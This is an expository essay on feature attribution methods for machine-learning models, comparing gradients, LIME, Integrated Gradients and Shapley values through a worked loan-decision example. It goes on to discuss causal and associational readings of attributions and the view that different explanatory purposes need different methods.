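# What kinds of explanation feature attribution can and cannot give

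## What a feature attribution is, and the different questions that "why?" can ask

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. A model turns a list of inputs, called features, into an output. For example, it might turn the entries on a loan application into a decision, or the pixels of a photograph into a label. An attribution method gives each feature a score for its contribution to one output. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered the output.

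We hardly need such a method for simple models. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the products, so the coefficient shows how the feature affects the output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) notes that tree ensembles and deep networks perform too many operations to be read this way. It also mentions legal pressure to explain models, from the "right to explanation" in European data protection law and from the notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down.

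*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the common example of a loan decision to introduce attribution as a measure of how much each feature influenced the decision on one applicant. An applicant who was denied a loan and asks "why?" may want to know that. She may also want to know what to do next, or whether the lender treated her properly, and those are different questions.

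### Four ways to produce a score

The simplest score is a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied gradients to image classifiers. One backward pass through the network gives a rate for every pixel, and these rates can be displayed as an image called a saliency map.

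A gradient describes the model only at the input itself, where the function may be flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger *x*. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the model's only feature gets no credit, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

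LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), instead runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random parts switched off, such as words in a text or patches in an image. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original and limiting the number of features. The coefficients of this linear model are the scores. In one test, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had picked up a quirk of the data set.

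Integrated Gradients is the remedy that Sundararajan and his co-authors propose for flat spots. It needs a second input, the baseline *x′*, which stands for the absence of the features; for photographs they use a black image. The method moves along a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

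Here *F* is the model, *i* is the index of a feature, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example with the flat function, the line from 0 to 2 crosses the sloped part, so the feature gets a score of 1.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. To find what one employee deserves, take some group of the others, note the profit without her, add her, and note the difference. The Shapley value is the average of that difference over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. With features as the players, the score of feature *i* is

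$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is a group of features (a "coalition") without *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so most software estimates the values. The common tool is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

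Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, the Shapley value and several other methods share the form of a constant plus one term for each feature that is present. They also proved that the Shapley value is the only method of this form that satisfies three conditions. The terms must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes without reducing that feature's contribution. Practitioners often cite this theorem as the reason to prefer SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem determines the scores only once someone has chosen *v*, and that researchers have chosen it in many ways, with very different results.

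### Baselines and completeness

Choosing *v* is hard because a model that expects three entries cannot run on two. To "remove" a feature, one has to replace it with something else, called the baseline.

A single fixed baseline is simple to use but easy to choose badly. Chen and colleagues take a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs and set every baseline value to zero. Being male then gets a score of zero if the data code men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model where men are coded as 1. Many users therefore average over a set of baselines, such as the training data, and their choice of set determines what the input is compared with. If the baselines are older men, the scores for an older man explain how his predicted mortality differs from that of other older men.

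When features are correlated, averaging also requires a choice about how to draw the substitute values. The marginal approach ignores the remaining features when drawing these values, whereas the conditional approach draws only values that fit them, so that a person's weight is never paired with an impossible body mass index. The conditional approach keeps the inputs realistic, but it also gives credit to features the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression in which seven of ten features had no effect, and the conditional approach still gave those seven non-zero scores. Chen and colleagues consider the conditional approach useful for checking whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through its correlates, but they favour the marginal approach for finding out which features the model's formula contains.

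Papers use the word "interventional" in conflicting ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use it for the marginal approach, whereas *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reserves it for substitutes that follow the causal structure of the data.

Both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value satisfy a property called completeness: the scores sum to the output minus the average output on the baseline. In symbols, with *f* for the model and μ for the baseline distribution,

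$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

For Integrated Gradients, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. For the Shapley value, it holds because adding the features one at a time, in any order, takes the output from its value with no features present to its value with all of them. Completeness is also called efficiency or local accuracy. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, because each score is a share of a known total, in the units of the output. Completeness is not guaranteed for plain gradients or for LIME with its usual settings.

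### One loan application in full

Suppose a lender's model uses three features, each with two possible values. It outputs 1 (approval) if income is high and either debt is low or credit history is long, and 0 (rejection) otherwise. The model rejects an applicant who has a low income, high debt and a long credit history.

The baseline here is uniform over all eight possible profiles. Three of the eight are approved, so the average output is 3/8. The value of a coalition of features is the average output over all combinations of the other features, with those in the coalition held at the applicant's values.

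| Features held at the applicant's values | Average output | What approval still requires |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | high income, and low debt or long history |
| income | 0 | impossible |
| debt | 1/4 | high income and long history |
| history | 1/2 | high income |
| income, debt | 0 | impossible |
| income, history | 0 | impossible |
| debt, history | 1/2 | high income |
| income, debt, history | 0 | impossible |

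Three features can be added in six orders. Each row below shows one order, starting at 3/8 and listing the change as each feature is added.

| Order of arrival | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, history | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| income, history, debt | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| debt, income, history | −1/4 | −1/8 | 0 |
| debt, history, income | −1/2 | −1/8 | +1/4 |
| history, income, debt | −1/2 | 0 | +1/8 |
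| history, debt, income | −1/2 | 0 | +1/8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−10/24** | **−1/24** | **+2/24** |

The scores sum to −9/24, or −3/8, which equals her output of 0 minus the average output of 3/8, as completeness requires. Low income accounts for nearly all of the rejection. High debt has a small negative score because it lowers the average output when it is the first feature known. Her long history has a small positive score.

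Changing the baseline changes these scores, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. If the baseline is an approved profile with high income, low debt and a long history, income scores −1 and the other two features score 0. If that profile has a short history instead, it is still approved, but the scores become −5/6 for income, −1/3 for debt and +1/6 for history. If the baseline is any profile with a low income, every score is 0, because the model outputs 0 for both profiles and for every mixture of them.

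The other methods have to be adapted because a yes-or-no rule has no slope. We can code high income, low debt and long history as 1 and their opposites as 0, then write the rule as income × (debt + history − debt × history), which gives the right answer for all eight profiles. At the applicant's profile, the gradient of this formula is 1 for income and 0 for the other two features. A LIME-style linear fit with equal weight on all eight profiles has slopes of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and these approach 1, 0 and 0 as the weighting narrows towards the applicant's own profile. The income slopes are positive while the Shapley value for income is negative, because a slope measures the effect of raising her income and the Shapley value measures the contribution of the low income she has.

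Integrated Gradients, averaged over the eight baselines, gives exactly the Shapley values. The two methods agree on any formula of this type, in which no variable appears with a power above one, but they can differ on others. Sundararajan and his co-authors give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, they calculate that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. They call the choice between those answers somewhat subjective.

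### Five questions about one rejection

Suppose the applicant writes to the lender and asks why the model rejected her.

She may want to know what the model responds to. An answer would list the features the output depends on, the direction and strength of each dependence, and the range of applications over which it holds. For this lender, the answer might be that income matters for every applicant with low debt or a long history. Debt and history matter only for applicants with high incomes, and each matters only when the other is unfavourable. An answer could also name feature values that determine the output by themselves (an abductive explanation), and here a low income is enough.

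Or she may be planning to apply again and want to know what change would have reversed the decision. The answer, called a counterfactual explanation, is an application close to her own that the model approves. With three features, we can check every case. She would be approved with a high income and the same debt and history, but not if she paid off the debt on her present income. To be useful to her, the change must also be one she can make. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call this task algorithmic recourse and treat it as one of the main things people want from attributions, along with finding out whether a model uses a feature it ought to ignore.

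Suppose the lender also refers some files to a clerk for a second look, an option that the rule above leaves out. The applicant may ask, "Why did you reject me rather than refer me to a clerk?" This is a contrastive question, and referral is its foil, the alternative she has in mind. A good answer would cite a difference between her file and the files that clerks receive. "Your income is low" would not answer her question if most of those files also show low incomes, even if income mattered a lot to the choice between rejection and approval.

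An engineer at the lender could ask "why?" about the same decision and want to know how the program reached it. The rule does not settle this, because programs that work differently can make the same decision for every profile. One program might check income first, find it low and stop without reading the debt and history fields. Another might combine debt and history first and then bring in income, and a third might look up the profile in a stored table of eight rows. An answer to the engineer would describe which parts of the program ran, what each part did and in which order.

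The applicant may also want to know whether the rejection was right. The answer must give reasons and judge the decision against a standard, such as lending law, the lender's published policy, or evidence that people with her profile tend to default. Its premises must also be true. If a typing error turned a high income into a low one, the lender made a bad decision even though the model applied its rule correctly. Two people who agree on every fact about the model could still disagree about whether the rejection was right, because one of them thinks it unfair to refuse everyone with a low income.

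### Three levels of causal question

Several of these questions sound causal, and causal questions differ in what it takes to answer them. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts them into three levels, which he calls association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining).

The difference between seeing and doing disappears when features are independent, as they are under the uniform baseline, so the example needs a more realistic set of applicants. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have high incomes, and 90% of those have a long credit history, compared with 10% of low-income applicants. The rejected applicant has a low income and a long credit history.

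| Level | Pearl's notation | Question about the loan | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(*y* given *x*) | Of the applicants with a long history, what share does the model approve? | 90% |
| Intervention | P(*y* given do(*x*)) | If staff entered "long history" on every form, what share would it approve? | 50% |
| Counterfactual | P(*y*<sub>*x*</sub> given *x′*, *y′*) | This applicant had a low income and the model rejected her. Would it have approved her had her form shown a high one? | Yes |

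The 90% arises because a long history is a sign of a high income, and everyone with both gets the loan. Entering "long history" on every form doesn't change anyone's income, so only the half with high incomes are approved. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, make the same point with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who finds the sprinkler on learns something about the time of year that they wouldn't learn by switching it on themselves. An intervention, in this sense, sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the system as it is.

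A counterfactual question is about how things would have gone for one individual, given what actually happened, had something been different. In Pearl's scheme, information from one level can answer questions at that level and below, but not above it. The lender's archive of past decisions is enough to get the 90% but not, by itself, the 50%. Even a controlled experiment on many people doesn't establish what would have happened to one of them under the treatment she did not get.

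A computer model is easier to experiment on than a patient or an economy, because anyone with access can change an entry in an application and run it again. This loan rule involves no chance, so one more run settles the counterfactual in the table. But that run shows only how the program responds to a changed form. If the applicant had really earned more, she might also have borrowed less, and working out what her form would then have contained requires a causal model of her finances, which the lender's software does not include. Chen and colleagues make this distinction for marginal Shapley values, which can be read as the result of interventions on the model's inputs, but not on the incomes and debts those inputs record. Sarpong and Commey are stricter, classing most attributions as associational, and as causal only under assumptions about where the data came from that users rarely state.

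## The view that attributions explain the causes of a model's output

The causal reading of feature attribution starts from the fact that a trained model computes its output from its inputs, and anyone who can run the model can set those inputs to any values. On this reading, if a method sets some of the inputs, records the output and turns the changes in output into scores, each score measures how much an input influenced the output. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021) defends a strong form of this view, that every method for explaining a model's predictions addresses a causal question, whether or not its inventors describe it that way.

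### Explanation by intervention

Watson takes his standard from the philosopher James Woodward. On Woodward's interventionist account, we explain an outcome by showing which interventions would change it. As Watson restates the account, an explanation that cites the inputs *X* = *x* for an output *Y* = *y* has to meet three conditions:

- Its generalisations are at least approximately accurate, and the input and output really were *x* and *y*.
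- According to the explanation, *Y* takes the value *y* when someone intervenes to set *X* to *x*.
- Some possible intervention sets *X* to a different value *x′*, and the explanation correctly gives the different value *y′* that *Y* would then take.

The rejected loan applicant's low income passes this test, since entering a high income would get her approved. Her high debt alone fails the third condition, because the program would still reject her if her debt were low.

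In Watson's example, software diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. His doctor could give the software an invented patient who is identical to Jack except for a lower heart rate. If the software doesn't diagnose the invented patient with the disease, Watson says, Jack and his doctor may conclude that heart rate is causally responsible for the original prediction.

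Watson argues that the usual obstacles to causal inference, such as an unmeasured factor that influences both a supposed cause and its effect, do not arise for a model that stays the same between runs, has no randomness and is easy to query. A model that is continually retrained, or whose output is partly random, does not meet these conditions.

Changing one input at a time can still miss causes. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of grass that gets wet from both rain and a sprinkler. Both are causes, but taking away either one alone leaves the grass wet. The lender's rule behaves the same way for an applicant with a high income, low debt and a long history. Changing only her debt or only her history leaves the approval in place, while changing both reverses it. The Shapley value gives both debt and history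 some credit because it adds each feature to many different groups of others. Against the uniform baseline of all eight profiles, her scores are 11/24 for income and 1/12 each for debt and history.

### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

Whether a Shapley value measures causal influence depends on how the software removes a feature. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was the right definition, and that attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates had made it worse. Many researchers call the marginal version interventional because it corresponds to an intervention on the inputs.

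The simplest example has two features that can each be 0 or 1. The model returns *x*₁ and does not use *x*₂. In the data, *x*₂ is always a copy of *x*₁, and 0 and 1 each occur half the time. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the average output is 1/2.

| Features held at their actual values | Conditional average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
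| *x*₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. If we observe that *x*₂ is 1, we can infer that *x*₁ is 1 too, so the expected output rises to 1. Setting *x*₂ to 1 gives us no information about *x*₁, so the expected output stays at 1/2.

Each feature's score is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. With conditional averages, whichever feature comes first raises the value by 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each scores 0.25. With interventional averages, *x*₁ adds 0.5 in both orders and *x*₂ adds nothing in either, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. Both pairs sum to 0.5, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Woodward's third condition favors the interventional scores, because no intervention on *x*₂ changes this model's output.

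To make the argument general, Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of a person or object from the values that someone plugs into the program. The two normally match, but an experimenter can break the link. If *T* is the set of inputs that the experimenter fixes, the expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})]$$

where the remaining inputs, $X_{\bar T}$, keep their usual joint distribution whatever the values in *T*. This is exactly the marginal average. The only causal knowledge it requires is that the program's inputs cause its output, so it does not matter how incomes and debts affect each other in the world. Sarpong and Commey, who class most attributions as associational, have in mind outside interventions on the features themselves, so their claim is compatible with this one. They also point out that the interventional and conditional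 versions agree only when the features are independent.

A drawback of the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. Watson reports an objection from the statisticians Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch, who note that shuffling pregnancy status in a data set that also records sex forces a model to make predictions about pregnant men. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may mean very little.

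The copy example has the same weakness if the model comes from a learning algorithm. The data give no reason to prefer "return *x*₁" over "return *x*₂" or "return the average of the two", because all three programs agree on every input that occurs. For the input (1, 1), their interventional scores are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), while their conditional scores are all (0.25, 0.25). Interventional scores therefore distinguish the programs, but they rely on the programs' behaviour on inputs that never occur in the data.

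Watson thinks the two camps are asking different questions. At the level of the model, Jack wants to know what made the software produce his diagnosis, perhaps because he suspects that it used his race, and interventional values suit that purpose. At the level of the system, he wants to know what in his body accounts for the disease, and Watson recommends conditional measures for that. But a conditional score can reflect a mere association, and Watson says that investigators must also build a causal model of the system.

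### Causes in the model and causes in the world

A medical example from Watson shows that an attribution can be correct about a model without identifying a cause in the world. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it predicted a low risk for patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. A negative score for asthma would be correct about the model and match a real association in the hospital's records, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects people.

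Lee and colleagues set a standard, "causal admissibility", for attributions that are meant to explain events in the world. A variable must score zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation consistent with what we have observed. They propose counterfactual Shapley values and prove that these meet the standard. The calculation requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from the others and from chance. A computer program's code contains the equation for its output, and the interventional score of 0 for the copied feature meets the standard. Somebody has to supply the equations for asthma and death, though, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that data almost never determine them.

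*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with nearly fifty authors, makes a similar distinction. It accepts technical analysis of models as legitimate but rejects drawing explanatory claims about real-world phenomena from that analysis.

### Suppressor variables

Asthma at least had a statistical association with survival. A model can also depend on a feature that has no association with the target at all. Let *y* be the quantity we want to predict and *n* some noise that is independent of it, and suppose we can measure two features:

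$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *y* exactly. On its own, *x*₂ provides no information about *y*, but the model must subtract it to remove the noise from *x*₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Suppose *y* and *n* both average zero, and in one case *y* is 1 and *n* is 3. Then *x*₁ is 4, *x*₂ is 3 and the output is 1. The interventional Shapley values are 4 and −3, so *x*₂, which carries no information about *y*, gets a score three times the size of the output. Conditional Shapley values also give *x*₂ a nonzero score. If *y* and *n* follow normal distributions with equal variance, the conditional scores are 1.5 and −0.5.

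*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. In the paper's simplified equation, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 129 is average both for a healthy patient who has eaten 110 units of carbohydrate and for a patient with diabetes who has eaten 10. For a given reading, a good predictor lowers the probability of diabetes as the breakfast gets bigger, so the Shapley value for a large breakfast is negative. This does not show that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

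Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both affect the glucose reading. Learning the value of a shared effect creates an association between its causes, which statisticians call collider bias. To avoid this, Martin and Haufe intervene on the other features instead of observing them. If someone sets the glucose value by hand, it no longer provides information about diabetes, and neither does the size of the breakfast. Martin and Haufe's modified score for carbohydrates is therefore zero, as is the score for *x*₂ in the algebraic example.

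This remedy requires a diagram of what causes what in the world. It also no longer explains the output of a particular trained model, because Martin and Haufe define their scores by the expected value of the target. They reject the simpler remedy of scoring each feature by its own association with the target, because some features are informative only in combination. For example, if the target is whether two fair coins landed the same way up, seeing only one coin doesn't help predict it.

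Defenders of the causal reading can reply that an attribution should include *x*₂. Raising *x*₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, and replacing it with its average of zero changes the output in the worked case from 1, the correct value, to 4. An engineer who saw a score of zero for *x*₂ might leave a faulty sensor in place and spoil every prediction. If a faithful explanation must show what the model depended on, *x*₂ should get a non-zero score.

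The reply answers the charge of unfaithfulness but leaves a practical problem. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that includes race or sex only to remove their influence from its predictions of reoffending. Such a model may be desirable, but a user cannot tell from an attribution alone whether a feature serves that purpose or acts as a shortcut to the answer.

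### An experiment with watermarks

Both sides of the suppressor dispute assume that attribution scores follow what the model has learned. Clark and colleagues tested this assumption with image classifiers. They had in mind a well-known 2019 result from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who applied an attribution method to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The method highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, and many people took this as proof that attributions reveal shortcuts.

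Clark and colleagues collected 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs and made three versions of the data set. In the "confounded" version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark, so the watermark was evidence that a picture showed a dog. In the "balanced" version, half of each class carried it, and in the third, no picture did. For each version, they trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. They measured accuracy as the chance, in percent, that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

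| Training data | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first row shows that the networks trained on confounded data used the watermark, since their accuracy fell by 13 points once it stopped being informative. The choice of test barely affected the balanced networks.

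The team then ran five attribution methods on every test picture, with and without the watermark. The methods were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. The researchers compared the average absolute score inside the watermarked area with the average over the whole picture. The ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, whichever data the network had been trained on.

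Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark scored highest in networks trained without watermarks. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which has no access to the network. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend far more on salience, meaning features such as brightness and sharp contrast in the test picture, than on how informative a feature is for the task.

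They checked this by reversing the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed nearly the same. Under Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermarked area now scored lower than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients scores reversed in the same way for two of the three kinds of training, while Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still scored the watermarked area higher. In a second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, all methods except Deconvolution gave more importance to the lightness channel in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had been trained.

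Some of this fits the causal reading. The networks trained without watermarks dropped from 89.8 to 84.7 when watermarks appeared unevenly across the classes, so the watermark influenced their outputs and a faithful method should mark it. The reversal may also come partly from the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline. If the baseline is all zeros, reversing the code changes the baseline from a black picture to a white one, which puts a bright watermark closer to it than before.

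The small difference in scores between confounded and balanced training is harder to explain away, because these networks treat the watermark in very different ways. Part of the reason may be that the signs of the scores were ignored. The watermark could then score as high in a network that subtracts it from the picture as in one that counts it as evidence for a dog. But a user who looks only at the size of the scores has the same problem. Clark and colleagues tested one type of network with the methods' default settings, and they did not control the information in the animals themselves, which may have scored higher still. Within those limits, the experiment counts against using such maps to find out whether a network has learned a shortcut.

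### Correlated features and retrained models

The copy example had three programs that fit the same data equally well and gave different interventional scores. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about collinear features, meaning features that are correlated with one another. Their subject is the ranking of features by overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values over many inputs. They define three properties of a ranking:

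- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance in that model.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that sum to a known total.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features *j* and *k* in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which *j* is more important and another in which *k* is. Suppose a ranking had all three properties. Because it is complete, it must rank one feature above the other, say *j* above *k*. Because it is stable, it must rank them the same way for both models. But to be faithful to the second model, it must rank *k* above *j*, which is a contradiction.

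The proof is short and depends almost entirely on its assumption, which Caraker and colleagues derive from symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles inside a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the importances exchanged. Real features are rarely fully interchangeable, and where one carries much more information than the other, the order of importance may be the same in most retrained models. The claim that ordinary training always produces models with different orders rests partly on an argument that Caraker and colleagues call informal. They also list exceptions, such as uncorrelated features, procedures that always yield the same model, and algorithms with a built-in bias toward certain features.

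For two interchangeable features, the theory predicts that two independently trained models will rank them in opposite orders half the time. The paper reports a measured rate of 48% on a standard breast cancer data set and unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. The theory is less accurate about the size of the effect. For gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, the basic formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the trees will use the leading feature 5.3 times as often as another in its group. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

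Caraker and colleagues are independent researchers. Their paper is a preprint from May 2026 whose title page names no journal or conference, and there is no sign that it has been peer reviewed. They verified the central proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line. This is good reason to trust the deduction, but the check does not cover the survey of data sets or show that the assumption holds for a given lender's data.

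The theorem limits generalisation from one trained model to the next. It does not undermine the causal reading of a single model, and the paper states explicitly that SHAP computes the correct Shapley values for each model. In the paper's lending example, retraining with a different random seed can change the top factor from income to the ratio of debt to income, which would change the letter sent to a rejected applicant. Each letter could still be right about the model behind it. The paper's solution is to average the importances over 25 or more retrained models, which brings the rate of disagreement below 1% and reports interchangeable features as tied. This average describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the particular model that rejected the applicant.

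### What a reader can infer from a score

If a feature's exact interventional Shapley value is not zero, the model's output depends on that feature. The value is an average of output differences between pairs of runs in which only that feature changes, so it can be non-zero only if at least one pair gives different outputs. The change of feature in that pair is the intervention that Woodward's third condition requires. Integrated Gradients supports the same inference, because its score can be non-zero only if the output responds to the feature somewhere on the path from the baseline. Conditional Shapley values do not support it, as the example of the copied feature showed.

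A score of zero proves much less. When the baseline was an applicant with a low income, every feature of the rejected applicant scored zero, even though a high income would have got her the loan. The size of a score is also hard to use for predicting how a model behaves when a feature changes. The score averages over many hypothetical settings, some of them unrealistic, and Bilodeau and colleagues have proved an impossibility theorem about such predictions.

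An auditor who finds a non-zero interventional score for race has shown that the program uses the race field for at least some inputs. If the score is zero, she should run the program on more applications that differ only in race before she clears it. She cannot learn from either result whether race is related to repayment among the lender's customers.

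## The view that one method cannot serve every kind of explanation

Explanatory pluralism is the view that people want different kinds of explanation of a model, and that a method that supplies one kind may not supply another. Watson's claim that every explanation method addresses a causal question is compatible with this view, because two causal questions can have different answers. Some pluralists go further and say that we can explain parts of machine learning only in non-causal terms.

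### Yao's four types

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations along two axes. The first runs from the workings of the model (mechanistic) to the people and institutions around it (social). The second runs from single outputs and single listeners (particular) to a model's usual behaviour and its fitness for the job people give it (general).

| Type | Position on the axes | Purpose | Yao's examples |
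|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | mechanistic, particular | find what in the model contributed to one output | saliency maps, LIME, Shapley values |
| Expectation | mechanistic, general | say how the model behaves across many inputs | models with a simple additive structure, guarantees of robustness |
| Explication | social, particular | make an output understandable to the person who receives it | better interfaces, scales that measure understanding |
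| Role | social, general | justify the use of the model in its setting | human review, regulation, plans for regaining control |

All the attribution methods in the table are diagnostic. Yao wants to call them "AI Model Diagnostics" so that nobody mistakes them for a full explanation. He compares them to an aeroplane's flight recorder. After a crash, the recorder may show which readings were abnormal, but investigators still have to look at the pilots, the maintenance crews and the industry's procedures, and recommend how to prevent another accident.

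The types also depend on one another. An explication needs an accurate diagnosis, because even one that a listener finds clear is of little use if it doesn't match what the model did. But a diagnosis and a role-explanation cannot replace each other. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, confirming that she is qualified shows that she was entitled to prescribe, but not whether she misread a test.

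The diagnostic type is too broad in one respect, because Yao defines it as identifying mechanisms inside a model, and a Shapley value identifies only which inputs mattered. Under the lender's rule, the rejected applicant's Shapley values are the same whether the program checks income first or looks up her profile in a stored table.

### Matching the method to the purpose

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that LIME, SHAP and similar methods suit the people who build a system better than the people it turns down. Builders want to know whether the system works as intended, while people it turns down want to know whether they were treated fairly and what to do differently next time. They say the methods suit builders better because they produce simplified models that hold only within a limited range. Such models are useful to someone who knows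 their limits, as Newtonian physics is to an engineer who knows where it stops being accurate.

An example they take from the computer scientist Tim Miller shows what a simplified model can leave out. Suppose you believe that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Hearing that it has three wings won't change your mind, since a bee can lose a wing, but hearing that it has two might persuade you that it is a fly. You would accept that it is a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "wings" can describe this, because the effect of missing wings depends on how many are missing and on the number of legs.

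Miller's review of research in psychology and philosophy found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, they expect one or two causes out of many, and they settle on those causes in conversation. A large attribution score may therefore belong to a feature that the listener already knew about or doesn't care about. Mittelstadt and colleagues favour counterfactual explanations for people affected by a decision, though they admit that a single counterfactual may not be the one the person needs. They also warn that whoever picks the explanation can use it to discourage people from challenging the decision.

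In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) gives a rule for fitting an explanation to its purpose. Which methods (instruments) are suitable depends on what is to be explained (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder) and why (the goal). In its basic form, the rule is that for a given topic and stakeholder, people ought to adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers the resulting end. A loan applicant with no technical background who asks about her rejection needs an explanation that connects her input to the output, and a detailed account of the system's internal processes is unsuitable. An applicant interested in machine learning might ask for both, so stakeholders alone don't settle the choice of method. Buchholz objects that European data protection law and the draft AI Act demanded transparency without specifying what it was supposed to achieve.

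The rule does not determine which methods serve which purposes, and finding that out takes evidence about methods and readers. Different purposes also don't necessarily require different methods, as Buchholz himself allows. A printout of the lender's decisions for all eight profiles would show both what the model responds to and what would have reversed the rejection. But it would not show which of several equivalent programs the lender runs, and even a description of the program would not settle whether its rule is fair. These two gaps make a stronger case for pluralism than the fact that different people ask for explanations.

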